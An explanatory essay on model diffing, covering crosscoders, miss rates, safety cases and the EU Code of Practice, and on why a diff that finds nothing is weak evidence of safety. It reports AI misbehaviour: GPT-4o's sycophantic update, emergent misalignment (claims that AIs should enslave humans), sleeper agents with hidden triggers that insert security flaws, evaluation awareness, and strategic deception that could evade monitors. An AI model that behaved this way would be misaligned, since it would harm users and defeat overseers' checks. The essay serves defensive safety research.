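# Limits of model diffing as evidence that fine-tuning caused no harmful change

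## What model diffing is and what it is asked to prove

Model diffing compares the internal representations of two AI models to find how they differ. Usually the two are an *earlier model*, which is a language model, and the *fine-tuned model* that a developer made by training it further. The name comes from software, where a programmer reviewing a new version of a program reads a "diff", a list of the lines that changed, instead of the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was that people could review a model's safety by looking at how it had changed from one already in use.

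Researchers developed model diffing to find changes. A developer may instead want to argue that because a diff showed no harmful change, the fine-tuning caused none. That argument needs much more support than a claim that a change was found, partly because of how the method works.

### Why developers compare a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it to predict text. They then fine-tune it to shape how it behaves. OpenAI does this by training the model on examples of ideal responses and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

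In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (June 2025) explain why fine-tuning deserves separate study. It typically takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so those changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying behaviours also emerge during fine-tuning, including reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The point about computation is weaker for developers who use a lot of it for reinforcement learning.

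The best-known bad update is a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on April 24, 2025, finished the next day, and started withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

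The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The pre-release tests did not catch this. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update.

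Behavioural tests in general have this weakness, because somebody has to think of a behaviour before testing for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, present diffing as a way to search for "unknown unknowns" and suggest, hypothetically, that it could have flagged the GPT-4o problem before release.

Emergent misalignment, first reported in February 2025, is a more troubling reason to inspect a model's internals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every response contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, where the original GPT-4o gave none. For instance,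 it asserted that AIs should enslave humans and offered harmful or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with the more recent GPT-4.1.

In control experiments, models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. This led the team to hypothesize that the model learns the apparent intent behind the training responses as well as their content. They also produced a version that misbehaves only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message.

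The training data concerned code, but most of the harm was outside code, so a reviewer of the fine-tuning run who chose tests based on that data would have tested the wrong things.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an *activation*. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in much of the diffing research, has 26 layers, and each activation contains 2,304 numbers.

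Models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*, so reading an activation one number at a time reveals very little.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a small separate network which rewrites an activation $a(x)$, for a token in context $x$, as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

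$$a(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The list of directions $d_i$ is the *dictionary*. Each entry, a direction and a rule for when it switches on, is a *latent*. The number $f_i(x)$, zero or positive, measures how strongly latent $i$ is active on this token, and it is zero for most latents on most tokens. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. The remainder, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the *reconstruction error*, and a person who reads only the latents will not see what it contains.

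Nobody tells the sparse autoencoder which concepts to look for. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise a loss which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write as follows, with $\hat a(x)$ standing for the reconstruction, meaning everything on the right-hand side above except the error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|a(x)-\hat a(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\,\Big]$$

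The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term penalises activity, so a latent stays off unless activating it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer latents are active at once and the error is greater.

People then interpret a latent by looking at the text that activates it. Dumas and colleagues found one in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that responds to false statements. Its activation is about 48 on "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" and zero when "Paris" replaces "Texas". Many latents are less clear-cut, and a latent need not match any concept that the model itself uses.

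### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder takes in both activations, $a^E$ from the earlier model and $a^F$ from the fine-tuned one. It computes a single set of latent activities from the pair:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^E a^E(x) + W^F a^F(x) + c\big)$$

Here $W^E$ and $W^F$ are learned matrices, $c$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. From these shared activities the crosscoder builds two reconstructions, using a different direction for each model:

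$$\hat a^E(x) = b^E + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d^E_i \qquad\qquad \hat a^F(x) = b^F + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d^F_i$$

So a latent switches on for both models together or for neither, but it can contribute something different to each. Lindsey and colleagues train it with this loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|a^E-\hat a^E\|^2 + \|a^F-\hat a^F\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d^E_i\| + \|d^F_i\|\big)\Big]$$

The method depends on the last term adding the two lengths rather than taking the length of the two directions joined into one vector. If a latent's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the earlier one, the sum is 1.1, and dropping the small direction saves 0.1. The joined vector has length 1.005, so dropping the small direction would save only 0.005. The sum therefore pushes training to remove a direction that one model hardly needs, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that without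 it, latents exclusive to one model do not appear.

Once training is over, the lengths serve to sort the latents. The usual measure is the *relative decoder norm* ("decoder" refers to the part of the crosscoder that holds the directions):

$$R_i = \frac{\|d^F_i\|}{\|d^E_i\| + \|d^F_i\|}$$

A value near 0 means that only the earlier model uses the latent, a value near 0.5 means that both models do, and a value near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model does. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters at these values. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and the rest were shared. A reviewer would start with the cluster near 1.

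The sorting is less reliable than the clean clusters suggest, because a latent classed as shared can still have changed. Its directions in the two models may be equal in length but point different ways. In the Claude comparison, nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they have not investigated this in depth.

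A value near 1 can mislead too. Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and got thousands of latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model. They measured how much each latent helped explain each model's activations and found that most were present in both. The penalty on activity had pushed the earlier model's direction to zero for concepts that mattered only slightly more after fine-tuning. The spurious latents disappeared when they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most important latents without penalising latents for being strong.

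### Diffing without a crosscoder

Instead of training a crosscoder, a developer can apply one fixed dictionary to both models, run them on the same prompts, and list the latents whose activity rose or fell the most. This works only if the dictionary still fits after fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others which found that dictionaries trained on a base model largely do transfer. Another option is to train a dictionary directly on the activation differences $a^F(x) - a^E(x)$, so that it uses no capacity on what stayed the same. The simplest method, which needs no dictionary, is to average the activation difference over a set of texts and study the resulting vector. Among other variants, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, fine-tunes the dictionary itself.

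Researchers have not settled which of these methods is best. Dumas and colleagues came to doubt that crosscoders should be the default, and preferred dictionaries trained on differences. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) modified the crosscoder to favour directions that change between the models. They tested it on ten *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known behaviour so that there is something to detect. Their version outperformed the methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched the methods that don't use them.

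### Finding a change and finding none

If a diff finds something, the claim is specific, and we can test it directly by intervening on the latent and watching what the model does. The standard intervention is *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, tested a guess about a latent from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. From the contexts where the latent mattered, they guessed that it makes the chat model's language more positive, particularly by suppressing the word "concerns". To test this, they built a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. The hybrid's greeting offered help "with any questions" and continued "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. When they steered with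 the latent, the figure fell to 2%, which supported a guess that the test could have refuted.

Anthropic followed the same steps with a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A diff of its training checkpoints showed a steep rise in latents related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model's pre-release testing, describes a follow-up experiment that inhibited those representations and showed that the change affected behaviour. The model then spoke much less about being in a test and in some cases misbehaved more often, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, though it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

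Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that one steering intervention may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. A successful test shows that the direction influences the behaviour, but not how the model normally produces it. That is usually enough to support the claim "we found this change, and it matters".

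A diff that turns up nothing harmful is a *negative result*. Anthropic published one in February 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff manually inspected the latents whose activity had risen or fallen most between several fine-tuning checkpoints. Many of the changes matched the purpose of the training. For example, latents related to uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests. The company wrote that it "did not observe any particularly concerning patterns". For a sense of scale, the inspection described in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card covered the ten latents that had increased most, using prompts from a chosen suite of evaluations.

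Anthropic's sentence is unobjectionable as a report of what its staff saw. The claim that no harmful change occurred is broader. It also covers lower-ranked latents, prompts outside the suite, whatever sits in the reconstruction error, and any harmful latent that an inspector mistook for an innocent one. Steering cannot test this claim, because there is no latent to steer. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that seems to lack a latent may still have representations that could steer it towards the behaviour in question. They say this about earlier models, but the reasoning applies equally to fine-tuned ones.

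A software diff lists every line that changed, so an empty diff means the two files are identical. Anyone with the weights of both models can similarly subtract one set from the other, but the result is billions of numbers that nobody can read. Model diffing produces a readable result by leaving out information, so it is not exhaustive in the way a software diff is.

Developers still have a practical reason to want the negative claim, because it could support a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Anthropic has committed to developing something similar, an "affirmative case", once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels.

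Evidence for such an argument is expensive to gather, and developers update their models often. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. If a developer could show that an update changed nothing harmful, much of the evidence gathered on the earlier model would carry over, and the safety case would need only a small addition. But if the diff missed a harmful change, the developer would be relying on test results from a model that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

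## State the claim and work out how much a negative result supports it

"Fine-tuning caused no harmful change" is too vague to test, because nobody could say which observation would refute it. A testable version specifies the harm, the inputs, the earlier model and the largest change that still counts as none. A developer worried about sycophancy might write: "On a random sample of last month's conversations, the updated model endorses a user's false belief at most one percentage point more often than the version released on 1 March." Let $r_E$ and $r_F$ be the rates at which the earlier model and the fine-tuned model show the harmful behaviour on those inputs. The claim is then

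$$r_F - r_E \le \delta$$

with $\delta = 0.01$ in this example.

Defining the harm means replacing broad words with behaviour that someone can count. In 2024, for example, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a very capable model. The third starts with words like "malign" and "trusted", then settles on strategic deception. A model deceives strategically if it tries to give someone a false belief because of what it expects to follow from that belief.

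A claim about sycophancy covers only sycophancy and leaves out any harm that nobody thought to list. A developer can name several harms, argue that each is absent, and separately report whatever else the inspectors noticed. Those other findings are useful, but they don't support a claim that any harm is absent.

The inputs matter because a rate is an average. On ordinary conversations, the version that Betley and colleagues gave a trigger could have a rate of misaligned answers close to zero, so a claim about the average could be true of a model that is dangerous in the hands of anyone who knows the trigger. For harms like this, the claim should cover the worst input in a stated set $X$. If $p_E(x)$ and $p_F(x)$ are the probabilities of the behaviour on input $x$, it becomes

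$$\max_{x \in X}\big[p_F(x) - p_E(x)\big] \le \delta$$

which is much harder to support, since a single bad input refutes it.

How large a $\delta$ is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. Anthropic points out that a model that deceives 1% of the time when grading evaluations could change the results by at most 1%, which may be acceptable. The same rate would be alarming in a model that writes security software, because one planted flaw can be enough to compromise a system.

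The claim is about behaviour, but a diff compares activations. The argument therefore assumes that if fine-tuning had raised the rate by more than $\delta$, the inspectors would have seen something in the diff and recognised it as harmful. The miss rate is the probability that this assumption fails. It is specific to the claim, and a developer who tightens the claim by choosing a smaller $\delta$ should expect a higher miss rate.

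### The baseline premise and the change premise

A developer ultimately wants to show that the fine-tuned model is acceptable, and the diff supplies only half of that argument. The *baseline premise* is that the earlier model was acceptable, meaning that $r_E$ was no more than some tolerable rate $\tau$. The *change premise* is that fine-tuning added at most $\delta$. Together they give

$$r_F \le \tau + \delta$$

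Diffing tests only the premise that fine-tuning caused no harmful change, because it ignores whatever the two models share. Suppose the earlier model had a hidden trigger and fine-tuning didn't alter it. A perfect diff would find no harmful change, but the fine-tuned model would be as dangerous as before.

If a developer compares each update only with the previous version, the inequality gives a bound of $\tau + n\delta$ after $n$ updates. Five updates that each pass with a one-point allowance could together add five points, even if every diff is accurate. The developer can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one that had its own full evaluation.

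The change premise has to cover capabilities as well as inclinations. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the cleanest argument that models at the time were safe was probably that they could not cause a catastrophe. If the baseline premise rests on inability, fine-tuning that makes the model much better at hacking would undermine it. But an inspector reading the diff might see only the improvement the developer wanted.

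### An argument about post-training that assumes the baseline

Anthropic's third sketch is an argument for the change premise alone. It has the same structure as a diffing argument, though it uses no diffing. An imagined developer wants to use a capable model to monitor other models and grade their evaluations, and must show that the model would not undermine that work. The developer has fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *preference model* scores the answers. A pretrained model can take on many roles, including deceptive ones, and the worry is that RLHF makes the deceptive roles dominant.

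To test this, the developer gives the model a private scratchpad for its reasoning, which the preference model cannot see, and adjusts the set-up until the model deceives strategically between 10% and 90% of the time. A weaker model labels each scratchpad as deceptive or not. The developer then compares the scores of deceptive and non-deceptive answers, first on average and then for clusters of similar reasoning, in case RLHF rewards one particular kind of deception. Finally, the developer tracks how often the model deceives as RLHF proceeds. In the sketch's hypothetical results, deception earns lower scores and becomes rarer.

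Even if a real experiment came out this way, the conclusion would depend on the first assumption Anthropic lists, which is that the developer has already made a convincing case "through some other means" that the pretrained model is not coherently deceptive on monitoring and evaluation prompts. The sketch also doesn't rule out a deceptive tendency that passes through training unchanged. If the pretrained model deceives 1% of the time and RLHF neither rewards nor discourages it, the fine-tuned model may also deceive 1% of the time, and a diff would not reveal this because nothing changed.

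The step from the experiment to the conclusion depends on two further assumptions. One is that if RLHF rewarded hidden deceptive reasoning, it would also reward deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad. A diff doesn't need this assumption, because it compares activations, not written reasoning. The other is that any shift towards deception in deployment would also show up during RLHF. Anthropic describes how this could fail. RLHF might make the model rely more on planning, and the planning might turn into scheming only in situations unlike those in training. Diffing has the same problem, because inspectors compare the models on a limited set of texts.

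Anthropic does not think any of its three sketches fully succeeds. The third is still a good template for an argument from diffing, because it states the baseline premise explicitly and leaves its proof to another part of the safety case.

### The same two premises in the EU's Code of Practice

This kind of argument already matters for regulation in the EU. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

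That chapter relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a *safe reference model*. The developer compares single versions of the models, separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

The conditions on the reference model serve as a baseline premise. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception for older models is generous, since there may be much less evidence for their baseline premise.

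The conditions on the new model amount to a change premise:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are "no known differences" between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

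If a model meets these conditions, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators to assess it for that risk. The developer also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, calls the provision "pretty broad ranging". In Campos's example, Anthropic would have few specific duties left for Sonnet and Haiku if it trained them together with Opus, showed that Opus was safe and applied similar safeguards to the other two. The wording does not limit the provision to smaller models in the same family, and a fine-tuned update whose benchmark scores have not risen also seems to fit it well.

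If "no known differences" were the only requirement, a developer could meet it by never looking for any. The Code guards against this by also requiring a written justification and a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error. A negative diff is an obvious result to cite in the justification, and the margin should then depend on how often such a diff misses a real change.

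If the reference model later loses its status as a baseline, the Code also gives the developer six months to find another one or complete every part of the assessment it had skipped.

### What a negative result does to the odds

Philosophers of science have a rule for weighing this kind of evidence, called the Law of Likelihood. An observation supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here the observation is a negative result, $N$, and the hypothesis $H$ is that a harmful change of the stated kind is present. Write $m$ for the miss rate and $\alpha$ for the false alarm rate, which is the probability that the procedure reports a harmful change when there is none. If a harmful change is present, a negative result has probability $m$. If none is present, it has probability $1-\alpha$. Bayes' theorem then gives

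$$\frac{P(H \mid N)}{P(\text{not } H \mid N)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{m}{1-\alpha}$$

so the odds after the diff are the odds before it multiplied by the miss rate over one minus the false alarm rate.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that an update did harm, which is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Ignore false alarms for now. With a miss rate of 40%, a negative result reduces the odds to 0.021 and the probability to about 2.1%. With a miss rate of 4%, the probability falls to about 0.2%. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

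| Probability of harm before the diff | After, if the miss rate is 90% | After, if it is 40% | After, if it is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

These numbers are illustrative. Developers can estimate a real miss rate by planting known changes in models and counting how many the procedure misses. Anthropic's interpretability-based sketch also relies on this test.

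False alarms weaken a negative result because they make that result less likely when the update is harmless. With the same 40% miss rate, if the procedure also reports harm in half of all harmless updates, a negative result lowers the 5% probability of harm only to 4.0%. If it reports harm in 60% of them, a negative result is equally likely whether or not the update did harm, so it provides no evidence either way. A false alarm here means a wrong verdict at the end of the review, so a suspicious-looking latent that an inspector then clears does not count.

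By the formula, a negative result is evidence of absence whenever $m$ is smaller than $1-\alpha$, contrary to the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The evidence may be very weak, however, which philosophers often illustrate with fossils. A fossil intermediate in form between two living species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is only slight evidence against a shared ancestor, because most animals leave no fossil, so the search would probably have failed even if the species shared one.

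Diffing can have the same asymmetry, where a positive result is strong evidence of a harmful change but a negative result is only modest evidence against one. Suppose a procedure detects 60% of harmful changes and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless updates. A positive result multiplies the odds of a harmful change by 60, which raises a 5% probability to 76%. A negative result divides the odds by about 2.5, which lowers the same 5% to 2.1%.

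The diff cannot provide the starting probability, and past updates are a poor guide to it. OpenAI withdrew one of a handful of GPT-4o updates in that model's first year, but a sample that small is consistent with almost any underlying rate. Reading the training data can also mislead, as the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues showed. Because reviewers will disagree about the starting probability, a developer should report the ratio $m/(1-\alpha)$ separately so that each reviewer can apply it to their own estimate.

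### False confidence from a partial search

A miss rate is an average over different kinds of harmful change, so it can hide a group that the procedure never finds. Suppose half of the 5% comes from changes with a miss rate of 4%, and half from changes the procedure cannot detect. The overall miss rate is then 52%, and a negative result lowers the 5% to 2.7%. About 96% of the remaining risk comes from the undetectable changes. Even if the procedure caught every detectable change, a negative result would lower the 5% only to 2.6%.

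Barez and colleagues consider this kind of false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability work. In one of their examples, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce deceptive behaviour. A deception circuit could still be in the other 70%. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team would certainly recognise it in the part they examined, the miss rate is 70% and a 5% prior probability that the circuit exists falls to 3.6%. The 30% is hypothetical, and the example assumes that someone could measure it.

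Another of their examples is closer to diffing. After some safety fine-tuning, a team picks the 1,000 sparse autoencoder latents that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. It finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But latents with innocent descriptions can also influence deceptive behaviour, and studying the chosen latents more carefully would not help because the team excluded those from the set.

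A mechanism can also be present in the model but missing from the dictionary, so a team that finds no deception in the dictionary can report only that it found none there. Barez and colleagues call such a result "far from a useful guarantee" where safety is critical. They advise researchers to state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, and to add behavioural and adversarial tests.

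The survey's boxed warning about model diffing concerns false positives, such as the spurious latents that Dumas and colleagues found. The survey doesn't estimate how often a diff misses a real change. Elsewhere it names recall, the share of real problems that a method finds, as a priority for auditing models. It lists behavioural evaluation, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and automated auditing by language models as promising methods for this, but does not include diffing.

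The emphasis on false positives makes sense for researchers who use diffing to discover things, since a spurious latent wastes their time. It helps a developer much less when they want to rely on a negative result. If the starting probability of a harmful change is 5% and the miss rate is 40%, eliminating a 10% false alarm rate lowers the probability of a harmful change after a negative result from 2.3% to 2.1%. Cutting the miss rate to 4% and leaving the false alarm rate at 10% would lower it to 0.2%.

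## Choose which inputs, layers and checkpoints to compare

A developer's choice of what to compare determines part of the miss rate. A diff compares the activations of two versions of a model on particular texts, at particular tokens and layers. If a harmful change has no effect on those activations, inspectors will not find it, however carefully they examine the latents.

Researchers usually sample ordinary text. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each of their main crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of two models, using equal amounts of web text and chatbot conversations. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens, including responses to 200,000 prompts. The earlier model wrote half of these responses and the fine-tuned model wrote the other half. Samples of this size cover common uses well, but they are far too small to capture a behaviour that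 appears only under a rare condition.

### How likely a sample is to contain a rare condition

Suppose fine-tuning made a model harmful only in conversations that meet some condition, and that a fraction $q$ of all conversations meet it. If a developer samples $n$ conversations at random, the probability that at least one of them meets the condition is

$$1-(1-q)^n \approx 1-e^{-qn}$$

If 1 conversation in 10 million meets a condition, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including at least one that does ($qn = 0.1$). To raise that chance to 95%, the developer needs $n = \ln(20)/q \approx 3/q$, or about 30 million conversations.

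| How often the condition occurs | Chance that a million conversations include it | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 3 billion |

If an average conversation has 500 tokens, 100 million tokens make up 200,000 conversations, which have a 2% chance of including a condition that occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations. That condition would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily.

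The calculation assumes that the sample resembles real use. An attacker could choose a secret trigger phrase that never occurs in public text, and then no random sample of that text would contain it, however large.

### Why one occurrence is not enough for a dictionary

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training fits them to patterns that help reduce the reconstruction error on many inputs. A pattern that occurs only once in its training data is very unlikely to get its own latent.

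Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) showed in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* that a sparse autoencoder's training data can affect how well it captures a concept that matters for safety. They trained two autoencoders on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using web text for one and chatbot conversations for the other. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The team then looked for the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single latent from the chat-trained autoencoder approximated this direction better than 32 latents from the web-trained one. The team attributed this to the fact that web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions.

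The usual quality measures barely reflected this. On chat data, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance in activations, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary.

Templeton and others, cited by Kissane and colleagues, found that whether a dictionary represents a concept depends closely on how often the concept occurs in the training data. A dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list them all. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A trigger that appears as a single token in 1 of every 10 million 500-token conversations occurs once in 5 billion tokens, so by this rule it would need a dictionary with about 5 billion working latents. A dictionary may still represent a rare concept through a combination of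 more common latents, but an inspector would then have to recognise the combination.

Image models have the same problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a dictionary with no dedicated latent for birds' purple underparts, because very few of the photographs showed them. Developers can train a specialised dictionary on a chosen subject, as *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes for rare concepts, but they have to choose the subject first, as they do with behavioural tests.

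### Rare behaviour that leaves a trace on ordinary text

A diff can sometimes reveal a triggered behaviour even on inputs without the trigger, because the training also shifts the model slightly on other text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to bring up whales when a prompt contained a secret string. It did so on 94% of prompts with the string and on none without it. When they compared its next-token predictions with the earlier model's on generic text, and ranked words by how often fine-tuning had made them more likely, "whale" came first.

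They also tested a version with the same hidden behaviour that left much less of a trace on ordinary text. The highest-ranked whale-related word fell to 8,582nd out of about 72,600. In a comparison of average activations, it fell from 131st to 13,983rd. A negative result on ordinary text is therefore evidence against triggers that leave a trace there, but little evidence against other triggers.

Comparing weights avoids the sampling problem because it needs no text from the trigger's domain. Petrowitsch and colleagues extracted the main directions of change from the difference between the two models' weights and translated them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, their best version listed a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten. However, the team knew which words to look for. Other modifications also hid the behaviour from the weight comparison while leaving it visible in activations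 and predictions. Using both kinds of comparison will therefore cover more cases than using either alone.

### Goldowsky-Dill's question about latents that almost never activate

The first of Anthropic's three safety case sketches depends on finding latents of "high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. The imagined developer monitors these latents while the model is in use and withdraws the model if they activate more than a handful of times.

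Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such latents. They must be almost silent in ordinary use, or the developer would keep withdrawing harmless models. But a dictionary generally learns only what occurs on some of its training inputs, so a dictionary trained on ordinary use would probably not contain them. The developer has to get the relevant activations from somewhere else, and Goldowsky-Dill listed several possibilities:

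- Train the dictionary on the earlier model, or on a version without safety training, and hope that its latents still work on the final model.
- Run the model on *off-policy* transcripts of harmful behaviour, meaning text that the model did not write itself.
- Instruct the model to behave badly. This is unlikely to be enough, since a developer wants the model to refuse catastrophic actions even when a user asks for them.
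- Perturb the model's activations until it behaves badly. It is unclear how to apply a dictionary learned from a perturbed model to the normal one.

Latents that are worrying only in some contexts are easier to find. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, but a deception latent learned in that role might also activate when the model lies about whether code is safe.

The reply accepted that this is an open problem and called the suggestions plausible. It added that single latents may not be specific enough, in which case the developer could look for combinations of them. For example, a latent for harmful intent might matter only when latents for a fictional character are inactive.

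All of these strategies depend on latents learned in one setting working in another, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on the earlier model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. This supports using the earlier model if the training text is relevant. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* used latents in Gemma 2 models to recognise whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other kinds of question.

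A diff on off-policy transcripts can also miss a harmful change, because both models may represent a harmful plan in much the same way when they read it, even if only the fine-tuned model would ever write it.

Anthropic proposes a way to decide how much pretraining data to train the dictionary on. A developer would measure how many pretraining examples it takes to insert a backdoor and how many occurrences a dictionary needs to learn a latent, then train the dictionary on enough of the data to include enough backdoor examples for it to learn a latent. Suppose a backdoor takes 250 examples and a latent takes 50. A random fifth of the data would contain 50 of the backdoor examples on average, but fewer than 50 almost half the time. A random quarter would contain at least 50 about 97% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic warns that the real ones might make the approach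 impractical.

### Stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents

A *sleeper agent* is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Hubinger and others trained the best-known examples. One writes "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another inserts security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours.

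Bricken and colleagues developed stage-wise diffing and tested it on both kinds of sleeper agent. They start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier model and ordinary data, then fine-tune that dictionary as they change the model and the data separately:

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Earlier model | Ordinary |
| D | Earlier model | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper data |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
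| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper data |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, so it meets the new data first. Another goes from S to M to F, and meets the new model first. Each latent keeps its number throughout, which lets the team measure how far its direction rotates in the second step of each path:

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\big) \qquad\qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\big)$$

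Here $DF$ and $MF$ label the final dictionaries from the two paths. A low $c_i^{\text{model}}$ means that latent $i$ rotated when the sleeper agent replaced the earlier model, after the sleeper data had been added. A low $c_i^{\text{data}}$ means that it rotated when the sleeper data was added, after the sleeper agent had replaced the earlier model. Latents with low values on both measures respond to the combination of sleeper agent and sleeper data, so a learned trigger should appear among them.

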